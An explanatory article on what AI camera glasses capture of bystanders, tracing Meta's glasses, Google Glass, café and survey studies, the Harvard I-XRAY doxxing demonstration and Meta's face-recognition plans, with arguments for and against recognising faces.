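# Bystander privacy and AI glasses: what wearable cameras capture of other people, screens and reflections

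## What do AI glasses record, and who counts as a bystander?

AI glasses are ordinary-looking glasses with a camera, microphones and a link to an AI model that interprets what these capture. Most have no display, so the wearer asks a question aloud and hears the answer through small speakers in the arms of the frame. AI glasses are a type of smart glasses. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 research papers, identifies smart glasses by five features: a light eyeglass frame, built-in sensors, computing on board or through a phone or server, a design suited to everyday use in public, and a clear view of the surroundings. Because they have sensors and are worn in public, they also capture people who never chose to be near a camera.

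The wearer is the person who owns or uses the glasses. A bystander is anyone else whose image, voice or belongings the glasses record, whether or not that person notices. A bystander can even be the main subject of a recording. The Next Web's *Seven million cameras on seven million faces* (2026) opens with a woman in a London shop. A man wearing camera glasses approached her, complimented her and filmed the encounter, and she found out only after the clip was online. When she asked him to delete it, he said that he charged for removals. She was the target of the recording, but she is still a bystander because she had no say in it. A colleague who is away at lunch is also a bystander if the glasses record a letter left open on their desk. The letter is incidental content, which is anything the glasses record that is not the purpose of the recording. A phone screen or a reflection in a window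 can also be incidental content.

### One question about a parking sign

Meta sells most of the AI glasses in use. Its short policy paper *Bystander Privacy* (2025) gives the example of a traveller in a foreign country who looks at a parking sign and asks, "Hey Meta, will I get a ticket if I park here?"

The wearer starts the assistant by saying "Hey Meta", so the microphones have to listen for those words unless the wearer switches voice controls off. Meta's *Multimodal generative AI systems* (2023), a system card (a developer's explanation of how the AI in a product works), describes the next steps. The glasses take a photo, and speech-recognition software turns the spoken question into text. To get an answer, the wearer also needs Meta's phone app and an internet connection. According to Meta's *How to use AI glasses*, the glasses can still take pictures without a connection, but the assistant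 does not work.

The photo then goes to Meta's servers. Safety software checks the input for harmful or offensive material, and the picture and text go together to a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. In the United States and Canada, that model has been Muse Spark since Meta introduced it on the glasses (Meta, 2026). According to the system card, such a model builds its reply one word at a time, predicting each word from the picture, the question and the words it has already produced. After final processing, the traveller hears the reply through the speakers. The request, image and answer remain in the phone app, where, according to Meta's help page, the wearer can find them under "Chats".

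Suppose a woman is walking past the sign. The camera captures her when it takes the photo, before any software has worked out what the question is about. The traveller cares only about the lettering, but the camera records whatever is in front of it, and the microphones may pick up the woman's voice if she is talking. Meta writes in its policy paper that it protects people by steps "like removing key identifiable information", but does not specify which information it removes or at what point in this process. Any information about her that remains goes with the image of the sign to the server and the model, and into the traveller's chat history. The spoken answer is about parking, so the traveller may never realise that she was in the photo.

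### Active capture and AI features

Meta distinguishes between two uses of its glasses' camera. "Active capture" means taking photos and videos to keep or share. "AI features" use the camera to answer a question or help the wearer in the moment, as with the parking sign. Meta justifies the distinction by comparing two people in a restaurant. The first photographs the room, and the other diners may want to know because the picture could end up online. The second asks for a translation of the menu and doesn't want to save or share anything. Because of this distinction, the recording light, a small LED on the frame, blinks for active capture but stays dark for AI features on all models except those from 2023.

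A diner at the next table appears in the picture whether the wearer meant to photograph her or the menu. The wearer's intention still matters somewhat, because the clip of the woman in London drew tens of thousands of views, while a picture of a menu will normally reach nobody the diner knows.

It also reveals little about where the picture ends up. Photos taken for the wearer's own gallery stay on the glasses and the phone unless the wearer chooses to share them, according to Meta's (2026) answers to common questions. A photo taken for an AI question goes to Meta's servers immediately. It does not appear in the wearer's camera roll, but Meta stores it, according to Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* Meta treats AI questions as the less intrusive use, but they can send a bystander's picture further than an ordinary photo would.

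### On command, in a session, or all day

How often the camera records matters at least as much as why. In the simplest mode, the glasses take a photo or start a video only when the wearer presses a button or gives a voice command. The parking question is an example of this mode, since one request produces one photo. Meta's Ray-Ban, Oakley and own-brand camera glasses all work this way.

AI glasses can also run a continuous session, which Meta calls live AI in its version. According to Meta's *How to use live AI on AI glasses*, the wearer starts a session by voice and can then ask one question after another without repeating "Hey Meta", while the assistant follows the camera's view. Pausing turns off both the camera and the microphone. Meta has been releasing the feature gradually in the United States and Canada. In its product announcements, Meta (2025) said that a session lasts an hour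 or two and that all-day AI was a technical challenge it was still working on.

A related feature, autocapture, blurs the distinction between the two purposes. Once the wearer starts a session, the glasses take a steady series of low-resolution images and record a video clip when the AI detects a moment worth keeping. Meta's *How to use autocapture on AI glasses* gives a birthday cake and a soccer goal as examples. The software analyses the scene, as in an AI feature, and starts active capture based on that analysis. The wearer has agreed to the session but does not choose each clip, and anyone who passes during the session may appear in the images.

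Always-on sensing runs continuously or every few seconds through the wearer's day, with no command for each picture and no session to start and stop. AI glasses in general are not always-on, and neither are Meta's newest products. In *Meta launches audio-only glasses and Gen 3 Ray-Ban with slimmer designs*, Schoon (2026) reported three releases in September: a slimmer Ray-Ban model, an audio-only line and an entry-level pair at $250. Public knowledge of Meta's work on always-on sensing comes mainly from press reports about a prototype.

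### The "super-sensing" prototype

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Meta was testing glasses with a capability called "super sensing". The glasses collect audio continuously and take a photo every few seconds, according to MacRumors' summary, *Meta's 'Super Sensing' Prototype Glasses Quietly Record Everything* (2026). The wearer can later ask an AI model what they saw or heard, or have it recount their day. Executives did not want the recording light to come on while these features ran. A software update might also bring the features to glasses that people already own.

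Under one proposal, Meta would not store the raw footage and audio, and the wearer could not retrieve them. Software would extract metadata (information about the images and sounds) and upload it to a server for the AI to search. Supporters of the design argue that it intrudes less on privacy. They are partly right, because wearers could not post the footage and contractors could not watch it. But the privacy benefit depends on what the metadata contain, which is unclear from the reporting. A text record of who was in a café, with whom and what they discussed could expose a bystander without any picture. Meta was also discussing whether to train its AI models on data from the glasses.

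Meta neither confirmed nor denied the report. Its spokesperson Dina El-Kassaby told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses*, that the company does not comment on internal prototypes. She said Meta builds privacy into new technology from the start, and pointed to its Aria research glasses, which she said can help people without capturing photos and videos as traditional cameras do. She added that Meta wants glasses that both wearers and the people around them will love.

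The account relies on unnamed sources, and the plans could still change. Battery life is also an obstacle. According to an earlier report covered in TechRadar's *Meta's next smart glasses might have an always-on AI*, super sensing drained the existing glasses in about 30 minutes, and Meta was aiming for hours on a single charge.

### How many there are, and who makes them

Meta sold more than 7 million pairs of smart glasses in 2025, according to *Smart glasses may be feeding your face to AI* (Komando, 2026). Shipments kept growing in 2026, although market researchers differ on how fast. *Over 4 mln AI glasses ship in H1* (Telecompaper, 2026) cites Omdia's count of 4.2 million AI glasses shipped worldwide in the first half of the year, more than double the number a year earlier, with over 80 percent of them from Meta. Counterpoint Research's *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in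 H1 2026* (Tang, 2026) reports that shipments more than tripled over the same period. Models without a display made up 96 percent of Counterpoint's total, and Meta held 94 percent of that segment, so it shipped roughly nine in ten of all pairs.

Other companies are stronger in the small market for glasses with a display. *AI眼镜上半年出货量暴涨263%，中国厂商拿下AR细分市场45%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, uses the same Counterpoint data and gives the Chinese maker Rokid 41 percent of that market, Meta 37, Even Realities 11 and Alibaba 7. Counterpoint also expects the next wave of products to include glasses with no camera, and glasses whose camera mainly gives the AI context and seldom takes photos. If that happens, more camera use will fall under what Meta calls AI features.

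Samsung is the next large company to enter the market. Its first smart glasses all have a front camera, run Google's Gemini model, work with iPhones and Samsung phones, and start at $395. Gizchina's *Samsung Gemini Glasses Ship Dec 10 From $395* (2026) lists the United States and South Korea as the first markets. Observers expect Apple's first pair, with cameras and microphones, in 2027. Snap said earlier in 2026 that it was preparing a consumer version of its Specs.

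### What wearers get out of them

Most uses of these glasses are harmless to other people. Mark Smith, a partner at the advisory firm ISG who wears a pair every day, told the BBC that he listens to music while washing up, takes phone calls, and takes pictures on his travels without reaching for his phone. Live translation is another common use.

The benefit can be larger for blind and low-vision people. They can ask the assistant to describe what is in front of them, or keep a live AI session open so they don't have to repeat the question. Meta gives the example of a person with a visual impairment asking where in the room they put their keys. Android Central's *Ray-Ban Meta tips and tricks* describes how wearers can also use the Be My Eyes service to call a human volunteer, who sees and hears what the glasses take in and guides them. Meta does not want people to rely on the glasses as a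 dedicated mobility aid.

This help depends on a camera that takes in the whole scene. A blind wearer who wants to know what is in a room needs the description to include the people in it, and cannot easily check who is in view before asking. A rule that kept bystanders out of every picture would therefore make the glasses less useful to the wearers who benefit most from them.

### Why the wearer cannot consent for everyone else

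A person who sets up AI glasses accepts the maker's terms. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that a wearer may have agreed to let Meta review material shared with its assistant, or use it to improve its products, while the people in that material may have agreed to nothing. The traveller at the parking sign has no authority to accept such terms for the woman walking past, and she can hardly refuse them when nobody has asked her.

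The wearer also has the privacy controls. Meta's app lets the wearer turn off the storage of visual data from AI features and delete old voice recordings. The woman has no such settings for a stranger's glasses, and she probably does not know whose they were. Komando reported that in the autumn of 2026 two US senators, Ron Wyden and Ed Markey, asked Meta whether bystanders can ever have such data deleted. Meta's spokesperson Tracy Clayton had earlier told the BBC that "the onus is ultimately on individual people" not to misuse the technology.

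AI glasses raise the same data problem as phones, but their cameras are harder for people nearby to notice. Taking pictures in public is legal in most places, and anyone who photographs a sign with a phone and uploads it to a chatbot also sends a passer-by's image to a server. Meta says that phones and action cameras have no recording light. But someone who lifts a phone to take a picture gives others a moment to turn away or object, whereas glasses sit on the face whether the camera is working or not. Smith, who likes his pair, told the BBC that most people he meets have no idea they are near a camera.

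## What happened when people first wore cameras in public?

Inventors wore cameras in public long before technology companies sold camera glasses. The best known is Steve Mann, an engineer at the University of Toronto. His inventions include EyeTap, a device that makes the wearer's eye work as both a camera and a display. Mann was reacting to the spread of security cameras, which organisations use to film the public even though their staff usually object when a member of the public films them. He called the reverse, ordinary people recording those in authority, "sousveillance", from the French words for "below" and "to watch".

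*Sousveillance* (Mann, Nolan and Wellman, 2003) describes five performances in which Mann and his students wore cameras in the streets and shops of a large Canadian city in 2001. On the street, the wearer's equipment filmed passers-by and projected their pictures onto the ground. People were often curious or amused, even when they could not find the camera, and they rarely objected to appearing in what looked like an advertisement. In shopping malls and stores, the wearer used a head-mounted camera that clicked loudly and flashed every 19 seconds, and staff often objected. Most relented if the wearer claimed to have no control over the device, or complained into a headset to a "boss" that people did not want their pictures taken. Staff objected more in casinos and jewellery shops, which had many cameras of their own.

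Mann and colleagues give no counts, so their account does not show how common each reaction was. Unlike people who pass a wearer of AI glasses today, the people on the street could also see their own pictures on the ground. According to *In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses* (Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno, 2014), Mann reported in 2012 that an employee at a McDonald's in Paris had assaulted him because of his EyeTap.

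Other early wearable cameras were used for lifelogging, which means keeping a continuous record of one's own life. SenseCam, for example, hung from the wearer's neck and took pictures automatically. In 2009, Nguyen and colleagues studied how people reacted to it by having wearers give short questionnaires to people they met. The wearers presented SenseCam mainly as an aid for people with poor memory or eyesight, and Denning and colleagues point out that this purpose may have affected the answers. A stranger may accept a memory aid more readily than a gadget for posting videos.

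### Google Glass

Google Glass brought wearable cameras to wide public attention. It was a light frame with a small display in front of one eye, a touchpad along the side, a microphone, and a camera that took 5-megapixel photos and 720p video. The wearer said "OK, Glass" followed by a command, or pressed a button on the frame. Google announced the project in 2012 and began delivering a $1,500 prototype in April 2013 to developers and winners of a social media contest, whom it called Explorers. It opened sales to the American public in spring 2014 and to the British public that June, at £1,000.

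Google relied on the Glass display to warn other people that the camera was in use. In a letter to privacy regulators, Google (2013) wrote that taking a photo or video lit up the display, which others could see, and that it forbade app developers from turning the display off while the camera was in use. But the display also lit up when the wearer scrolled through other items, so a person across the table could not tell from the display alone whether the wearer was filming or reading a message.

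### Bars, casinos and cinemas

The 5 Point, a bar in Seattle, issued the first ban on Glass in March 2013, before any of the Explorers had a pair. Its owner, Dave Meinert, admitted that the ban was partly a joke to get a reaction on Facebook, The Washington Times (2013) reported. But he was partly serious, because his customers wanted to go unrecognised and the bar already stopped people from taking unwanted photos of others.

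In casinos, the concern was cheating. In June 2013 New Jersey's gaming regulator ordered Atlantic City's 12 casinos to stop customers from using Glass. It was concerned that a poker player could broadcast a hand to an accomplice, according to Parry (2013) in *Casinos ban gamblers from using Google Glass*. Nevada's regulator recommended that casinos keep smart glasses off the gaming floor, although its enforcement chief, Jerry Markling, told Andrusewicz (2013) that the device had legitimate purposes. Caesars Entertainment said it was applying existing rules against computers and recording devices at the tables, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Las Vegas casinos, others ban gamblers from using Google Glass*.

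The film industry was worried about piracy. In October 2014, two trade bodies, the Motion Picture Association of America and the National Association of Theatre Owners, added wearable devices to their joint policy against film theft (MPAA, 2014). Audiences were to turn these devices off and put them away, as they did with phones. Cinema operators were free to ignore this guidance, according to *US theaters advised to ban 'smart' watches and glasses* (2014).

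Of these bans, only the bar's was meant to protect customers' privacy. The casinos were protecting their games, and the film industry was protecting its films. The evidence of hostility between individuals is more anecdotal. In February 2014 a woman who had worn Glass in a San Francisco bar said that people there had insulted and assaulted her, and witnesses suggested that customers were upset about possibly being recorded. "Glasshole" became a popular insult for wearers who behaved badly.

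### Questions from Congress and privacy regulators

In May 2013 eight members of the US House of Representatives, from both parties, wrote to Google's chief executive, Larry Page. In the letter, which KQED quotes, they asked what Google was doing to protect people who did not use Glass, and whether face recognition could reveal personal information about anyone the wearer looked at.

Google soon told developers that it would not approve any face recognition apps for Glass "at this time". It also said it would not add face recognition to its own products without strong privacy protections, according to *Google nixes face recognition features* (2013). Google could still reverse this decision later, and the ban covered only apps that went through Google. In July 2013 Stephen Balaban, a co-founder of the software company Lambda Labs, got a face-scanning app running on Glass using an operating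 system that Google had not approved.

Google formally answered the lawmakers in June. It did not plan to change its privacy policy for Glass, according to MarTech's *Google Tells Congress*. Joe Barton, the Texas Republican who co-chaired the group, complained that Google had answered some questions inadequately and others not at all, according to Scientific American's *Google Glass Privacy Concerns Persist in Congress*.

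Privacy regulators outside the United States asked similar questions. On 18 June 2013, Canada's privacy commissioner, Jennifer Stoddart, and 36 counterparts sent Google a joint letter, reproduced in full in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Data protection authorities urge Google to address Google Glass concerns* (2013). They wrote that most of them had received no details from Google and knew about Glass mainly from media reports. Their eight questions covered what data Google collected and shared, and what it was doing about the secret collection of information about other people. They also asked whether Google would share the results of any privacy risk assessment and let them test the device.

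Peter Fleischer, Google's global privacy counsel, replied nine days later. He described the voice commands, the lit display and Google's refusal to approve face recognition apps. He also listed ways for the wearer to delete items and erase a lost device, but people in the wearer's photos could not use these controls. He did not say whether the regulators could test Glass or see a risk assessment.

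### What café customers thought

While regulators were writing to Google, Denning and colleagues were asking people in Seattle how they felt about sitting near such glasses. They held 12 sessions in eight cafés over three and a half months in the spring and summer of 2013. One researcher sat and worked while wearing a mock-up made of video glasses with a non-working camera attached. The other approached customers, mainly people who had reacted to the glasses or had probably noticed them. Thirty-one people agreed to an interview and four declined. The interviewer took notes instead of recording, partly so that people who dislike being recorded would still take part.

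Eleven of the 31 had paid no particular attention to the glasses, even though the researchers had looked for people likely to have noticed them. Sixteen were indifferent to being near a recording device of this kind, 12 reacted negatively and one positively, and some had mixed feelings. Many of those who did not mind said that phones and security cameras could already film them anywhere in public.

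People who saw a difference mostly said the recording was hard to notice, and 16 of the 31 raised this. A 20-year-old dance student asked whether the device blinks. She said that filming with a phone is obvious, but with glasses she would wonder whether the wearer was recording her conversation.

Few people objected to every kind of recording. Most said whether they minded depended on the place, and they named bathrooms, bedrooms, locker rooms and other people's homes as off limits. What they were doing at the time and where the video might end up also mattered. One woman did not want a wearer looking over her shoulder at a cash machine. For others, it depended on the wearer. A retired marine biologist said he would look the man over and not mind if he seemed ordinary.

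The most serious objections were about identification. A foster parent worried that someone might recognise the children in her care. A woman who worked in social services feared that abusive former partners could use footage to find victims of domestic violence. Either harm could come from a video that shows the person only in the background.

Seventeen people wanted wearers to ask permission before recording them, while seven did not want this or did not care. For many, the answer depended on whether they were the focus of the recording, and some thought asking would be impractical. Twelve were interested in a device that could block others from recording them, six were not, and the rest gave no clear answer. Interest depended on the device's cost, size and ease of use.

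Denning and colleagues treat their counts as a rough guide. They interviewed a few people in one city with many technology companies, and did not approach anyone absorbed in a laptop or a deep conversation. They also warned that attitudes could change as the novelty wore off. A much later survey suggests that place still matters. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 232 current or potential wearers and 293 bystanders in China about a range of situations. In sensitive settings, between 65 and 90 percent of the bystanders said they would do something to protect themselves. They were responding to imagined scenes, and people may do less when a real wearer is sitting opposite them.

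### Did privacy concerns end Google Glass?

Google stopped selling Glass to consumers in January 2015. People often blame privacy concerns, and Wang and colleagues claim more broadly that unresolved privacy tensions have repeatedly led to public backlash and to products leaving the market. This explanation seems at least partly right. The insults and the regulators' letters gave Glass a bad name before most people had seen a pair, and few people want to wear something that makes strangers suspicious of them.

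But Glass had other problems that could have kept sales low even without privacy concerns. It cost $1,500. People who needed prescription lenses had to wait until January 2014 for suitable frames, which cost another $225. The display made the wearer look odd, and Google seems to have recognised this, because in March 2014 it partnered with Luxottica, the owner of Ray-Ban, to design more frames.

It was also unclear what Glass was for. It could show messages and directions, search the web and take pictures, all of which a phone already did. Google's early terms barred developers from charging for apps or showing ads, so they had little reason to build better uses for it. After sales ended, Tony Fadell, a former Apple executive, took over the redesign and reportedly would not release a new version until it was perfect, which suggests that Google saw the product itself as unfinished.

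Glass lasted much longer at work. Companies such as Boeing and General Electric tested a new version in their factories, and Google sold workplace editions from 2017 until March 2023. A mechanic with both hands full can use instructions on a display, and the employer pays for the device. This suggests that price and usefulness mattered a great deal, but it does not rule out privacy as a factor, because a factory has few strangers and a manager can tell the staff about the cameras.

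Meta's later glasses also film people who have not agreed to it, yet they sell in the millions. Privacy objections alone are evidently not enough to stop a product that is cheap and looks good. Such objections probably damaged Glass, but an expensive prototype with few uses would have struggled anyway.

### Spectacles and Ray-Ban Stories

Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, took a simpler approach in 2016 with Spectacles, $130 sunglasses that recorded short clips and had no display. A ring of small lights showed when the wearer was recording, which made the camera easier to spot than on most later products.

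Facebook, which renamed itself Meta soon afterwards, chose a more ordinary look. It launched Ray-Ban Stories on 9 September 2021 with EssilorLuxottica, which Luxottica had since become part of. The glasses had two 5-megapixel cameras but looked like normal Ray-Bans, and Lewis Silkin's *The new smart Ray-Ban Stories glasses aren't quite so smart* (2021) identifies this resemblance as the main data protection problem. Wearers could take photos, listen to music and make calls. Video clips could last up to 30 seconds, and a small light above the lens came on during recording, according to ITPro's *Irish DPC threatens probe over Facebook’s Ray-Ban smart glasses*.

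Eight days after the launch, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2021) published a statement saying that it and the Garante, its Italian counterpart, were concerned about the glasses. The Irish regulator's view carried weight because Facebook had its European headquarters in Dublin. The two regulators accepted that phones also record other people, but argued that a phone or camera is generally visible while it records, so people know they are being recorded, whereas the glasses had only a "very small indicator light". Facebook and Ray-Ban had not shown them that anyone had tested the light thoroughly in the field. The regulators called on Facebook to demonstrate that the light worked and to run a campaign to inform the public about the glasses.

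In 2013, regulators asked Google broad questions about a prototype, including whether they could try it themselves. The glasses regulators asked about in 2021 were already on sale, and the regulators focused on whether one small part served its purpose.

### How today's glasses differ from Glass

The biggest change for bystanders is how the devices look. Glass was easy to recognise, so the bar in Seattle could ban it and a stranger could object to it. A ban is harder to enforce when the device looks like any other pair of glasses. Wang and colleagues compare phones, headsets and camera glasses, and rate camera glasses as the hardest for bystanders to interpret. Fewer confrontations today may mean that people have accepted the cameras, or only that they have not noticed them.

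Price affects how often people meet someone wearing camera glasses. Meta's entry-level pair costs a sixth of what Google charged for Glass. In 2013 a person could reasonably assume that another person's glasses had no camera, and eight people in the Seattle study said nobody would expect such devices to be recording because they were rare. One man thought people would realize that the glasses might be recording if they became popular, but he was looking at a mock-up with a visible camera.

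Battery power also lasts longer now because most of today's glasses have no display, whereas Glass had to power both a display and a camera. The battery still cannot run live AI all day.

The last change is that AI can interpret images without a separate app for each task. Glass could already interpret some of what its camera captured, but each task needed its own app, such as Word Lens, a translator for printed text that Google demonstrated in November 2013. In 2023 Meta replaced Ray-Ban Stories with the Ray-Ban Meta glasses and began adding its general-purpose AI assistant. A stranger in the background of a Glass photo usually went unnoticed unless someone looked for her, but software can now describe her within seconds.

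## Can a wearer find out who a stranger is?

An AI model can describe a stranger without identifying her. To learn her name, the wearer needs face recognition, software that compares her face with faces already linked to names. Meta had not added face recognition to its glasses as of September 2026. But two students showed in 2024 that a wearer could get a stranger's name, and much more about her, by connecting the glasses to online services that anyone can use.

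### How software matches a face

Face recognition software starts by finding the faces in a picture and cropping each one. A neural network, a program that has learned from many example photos, then converts each cropped face into a list of numbers called a faceprint. Developers train the network until two photos of the same person give more similar numbers than photos of different people do.

To compare two faces, the software measures the distance between their faceprints and reports a match if it is below a threshold the developer has chosen. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches, where the software mistakes one person for another, but it also misses more real matches, for example when a friend is standing in poor light.

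Whether a wearer can identify a stranger depends on which faceprints the software has for comparison. A phone might hold a few hundred named faceprints of the wearer's friends and colleagues. A stranger's faceprint would not be among them, so the software should find no match. A face search engine compares her picture with faces collected from public web pages and shows the pages where similar faces appear. A staff page or an old news photo can be enough to identify her, even if she has never heard of the service.

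A larger collection of faces also produces more errors, because it contains more lookalikes. Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly matches one in every million pairs of different people. If it compared each stranger with 200 of the wearer's contacts, it would falsely match about one stranger in 5,000. If it compared a single stranger with a billion faces from the web, it would produce about 1,000 false matches. Real error rates vary with the camera, the light and the people involved.

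### The Harvard demonstration

In 2024 AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, two Harvard undergraduates, built I-XRAY, a system that linked Ray-Ban Meta glasses to a public face search engine and public records. According to 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses*, it could find a person's name, home address, phone number and family members. Engadget's *Students used Meta's smart glasses to automatically dox strangers* also lists the person's occupation and part of their Social Security number.

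The students tried the system on people who did not know about the test. *Could Strangers Become a Thing of the Past?* (Henkel and Kremer, 2024) describes a clip in which Ardayfio approached a woman at a subway station near Harvard. He greeted her by name and suggested that they had met through the Cambridge Community Foundation. She agreed, smiled and got up from her seat, although they had never met. Ardayfio won her trust with her name and one plausible detail, and did not need her address.

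The video is weaker evidence of how often the system worked, since the students chose which encounters to show. They said they had identified dozens of people, but others disputed some of the results. The system also failed to identify a journalist who had already opted out of the search engine.

Nguyen and Ardayfio said they would not release their code or sell the system. Harvard's Library Innovation Lab notes that they published advice on how people can remove themselves from the databases it uses. They wrote the code in four days and took a month to decide whether to post the video. Ardayfio told Henkel and Kremer that the people who now knew about such tools far outnumbered those who would misuse them. But how much each person gains or loses also matters. One stalker can do serious damage, while a viewer who hears about the danger gains little without opting out. Privacy experts also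 doubt that anyone can disappear completely from face search results, and the students conceded that other search engines might offer no way to opt out.

Meta responded to the video by citing the recording light. The light shows a bystander that the camera is on, but not that software is looking her up.

The students could have used many other cameras but, according to Engadget, chose Meta's glasses because they look almost the same as ordinary ones. Meta's decisions about face recognition cannot fully protect strangers, because a wearer can send pictures to another company's software. Google's 2013 ban on face recognition apps for Glass had the same gap.

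### Meta's plans for NameTag

Facebook once used face recognition to help people tag friends in photos. It shut the system down in 2021 and has paid $2 billion to settle lawsuits in Illinois and Texas over collecting facial data without permission. Meta considered adding face recognition to its first Ray-Ban glasses in 2021 but left it out because of technical problems and ethical concerns.

On 13 February 2026 The New York Times reported that Meta planned to bring facial recognition back. The Oman Observer republished the article as *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses* (2026). The feature, called Name Tag inside Meta (NameTag in later reports), would let wearers identify people and get information about them from Meta's AI assistant. Four people involved in the plans said it could arrive that year. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted the feature to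 set the glasses apart from competing products and make the assistant more useful.

Meta had not decided whom the glasses would recognise. One option was to include only people connected to the wearer on a Meta platform. Another was to also include strangers with a public account on a Meta service such as Instagram. Two of the newspaper's sources said wearers would not be able to look up just anyone they met.

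In an internal document from May 2025, Meta staff wrote that the feature carried "safety and privacy risks". They planned to offer it first to attendees of a conference for the blind, which Meta did not do that year, and then to the general public. They expected to launch in a "dynamic political environment", when groups likely to attack the feature would be busy with other concerns. Meta told the newspaper that it was still considering its options and would take "a thoughtful approach" before any release, but the document's reasoning about timing makes that assurance harder to believe.

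In January 2025, Meta also reduced its privacy teams' influence over product releases and limited how long reviews could take. A 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, requires the company to review new products for privacy risks. Andie Millan, a director of risk review, told employees that the changes would "push the bounds" of the settlement.

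The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wrote to the FTC and state authorities on the day the newspaper published its report. EPIC (2026) asked them to investigate the plan and keep the feature off the market. On 31 March, EPIC and 63 other groups wrote to Meta, its manufacturing partner EssilorLuxottica and several US authorities. They called the plan "dangerous and reckless" and argued that it would harm people whether or not they used Meta's products. PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026) puts the number of groups that urged Meta to drop the plan at more than 70. Three US senators also asked Meta for details.

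### Dormant code on people's phones

On 4 June 2026 the technology magazine WIRED reported that much of NameTag was already on people's phones, after examining the code of the Meta AI app, which wearers use with their glasses. People had downloaded the app more than 50 million times (Horne, 2026, *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*). Meta had added core parts of the system as early as January, including one AI model to detect faces, another to crop them, and a third to turn them into faceprints for comparison with others stored on the phone. A version from May appeared to rename the feature "Connections", and its text invited wearers to "remember the people you met".

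The feature did not appear to be switched on for consumers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, confirmed WIRED's findings, according to *VICTORY* (Quintin and Alajaji, 2026). The group used static analysis, examining the app's code without running it. This method can show what a program is built to do, but not how accurately it would recognise people in a crowded street.

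Before WIRED published its report, Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, refused to explain how the system would work, saying "the feature does not exist", according to The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*. Another spokesperson, Ryan Daniels, said the code only showed that Meta was exploring such features and that nothing had shipped to consumers. On 8 June Stone called the feature "purely exploratory". Wearers apparently could not use it, but Meta had already sent working parts of the system to millions of phones without telling their owners.

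On 5 June, one day after the report, Meta released an app update that removed nearly all of this code, along with a folder meant for pictures and faceprints of people the software had failed to recognise. A few fragments stayed, including an inactive link for opening a recognised person's profile. Meta did not answer when WIRED asked why it had removed the code, or whether it had planned to do so before the report. The timing suggests that the publicity at least hastened the decision.

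EFF welcomed the removal but expected Meta to try again, partly because the company would not say whether NameTag might return. Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts said that removing the code did not undo the decision to ship it, and called for stronger privacy laws.

In July, Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, confirmed in an interview that the company was still exploring face recognition for its glasses (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*). In August, a newly published Meta patent described a system that would identify people by their faces, create a series of video clips and give the wearer a highlight reel of the evening (Cox, 2026, *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People*). The patent is only weak evidence of a coming product, because companies patent many ideas that they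 never sell. In mid-September, *Your Glasses Shouldn’t Be Able to Dox Me* (Collins, 2026) still described face recognition as something Meta was exploring.

### The case for recognising faces

A blind person may not know that a friend is in the room until the friend speaks. Bosworth said that blind people ask Meta for help with this more than anything else, and that they want to know which of their acquaintances are in the room. He also described a group of veterans with brain injuries who wanted help remembering who they were talking to and how they knew them. People with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, have trouble recognising faces even with good eyesight and could also benefit. Ardayfio has suggested that a modified I-XRAY could help people with Alzheimer's disease recognise their relatives.

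Others besides Bosworth, whose company sells the glasses, have made this case. Mark Riccobono, president of the National Federation of the Blind, told The New York Times that he would support offering the glasses to people at his group's conference, although he knew of no specific plan to do so. Mike Buckley, chief executive of Be My Eyes, said he had talked with Meta about such glasses for a year and called them important for people with little or no sight. His company works with Meta, so he is less independent than Riccobono.

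Nearly all these uses involve people the wearer has already met. Nguyen suggested one exception, where emergency crews could match unidentified patients to their medical records. But an ambulance service could use its own equipment for this, with rules about who may search and when. The case for helping people recognise acquaintances is therefore much stronger than the case for letting everyone look up strangers.

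### The case against

People in public can usually assume that most people who see them do not know who they are. Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU calls this "practical anonymity". Passengers on a train can see a woman's face but normally cannot find out where she lives. With a face search engine, one of them could find out without speaking to her. Someone could also use a face search engine to identify people at a protest.

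Identifying strangers through smart glasses could help stalkers in particular. According to Henkel and Kremer, people have reportedly used the search engine behind I-XRAY to stalk women and girls. The search engine's operator has blocked access in 27 countries, including Iran, China and Russia, citing the risk that governments would use it against political dissidents.

Collins recounts a case much like that of the woman in the London shop. A man wearing camera glasses filmed a woman named Toluwa in an airport lounge, asked for her phone number and posted the video against her wishes. Strangers later recognised her in public. If a man like this also had a working face search, he might find a woman's number even after she refused to give it.

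False matches cause a different kind of harm. If the glasses give a blind wearer the wrong name, he may greet a stranger as a friend, which is embarrassing but soon over. If they confuse a woman with someone who has a criminal record, the wearer may treat her as dangerous without her knowing why. Collins cites warnings from civil liberties groups that face recognition is more likely to misidentify people of colour. Neither Collins nor the reports on I-XRAY and NameTag give error rates, so it is unclear how common such mistakes would be on glasses.

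More accurate software would reduce false matches, but it would also help a stalker find the right person. So accuracy alone cannot make a tool for identifying strangers acceptable.

### Would it help to recognise only people the wearer knows?

Bosworth says the idea is to help wearers identify people they know, without a central database of faces. This would prevent the kind of search that the Harvard students demonstrated. But the glasses would still have to scan strangers.

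Suppose a blind man wears glasses that recognize his friends, and he walks into a café where two of the 30 customers are on his list. To identify those two, the software has to find every visible face, compute a faceprint for each, and compare it with the list, so it also computes faceprints of strangers. Software that blurs faces has to find them too, but it doesn't have to identify them.

The effect on the 28 strangers depends on what happens to their faceprints. If the phone deletes the faceprints immediately and sends nothing to a server, the strangers lose little, because the man never learns their names and no record remains for anyone to search later. Some people would still object to a device measuring their faces without asking, and biometric privacy laws may require their permission. But this would intrude on them much less than looking them up on the web.

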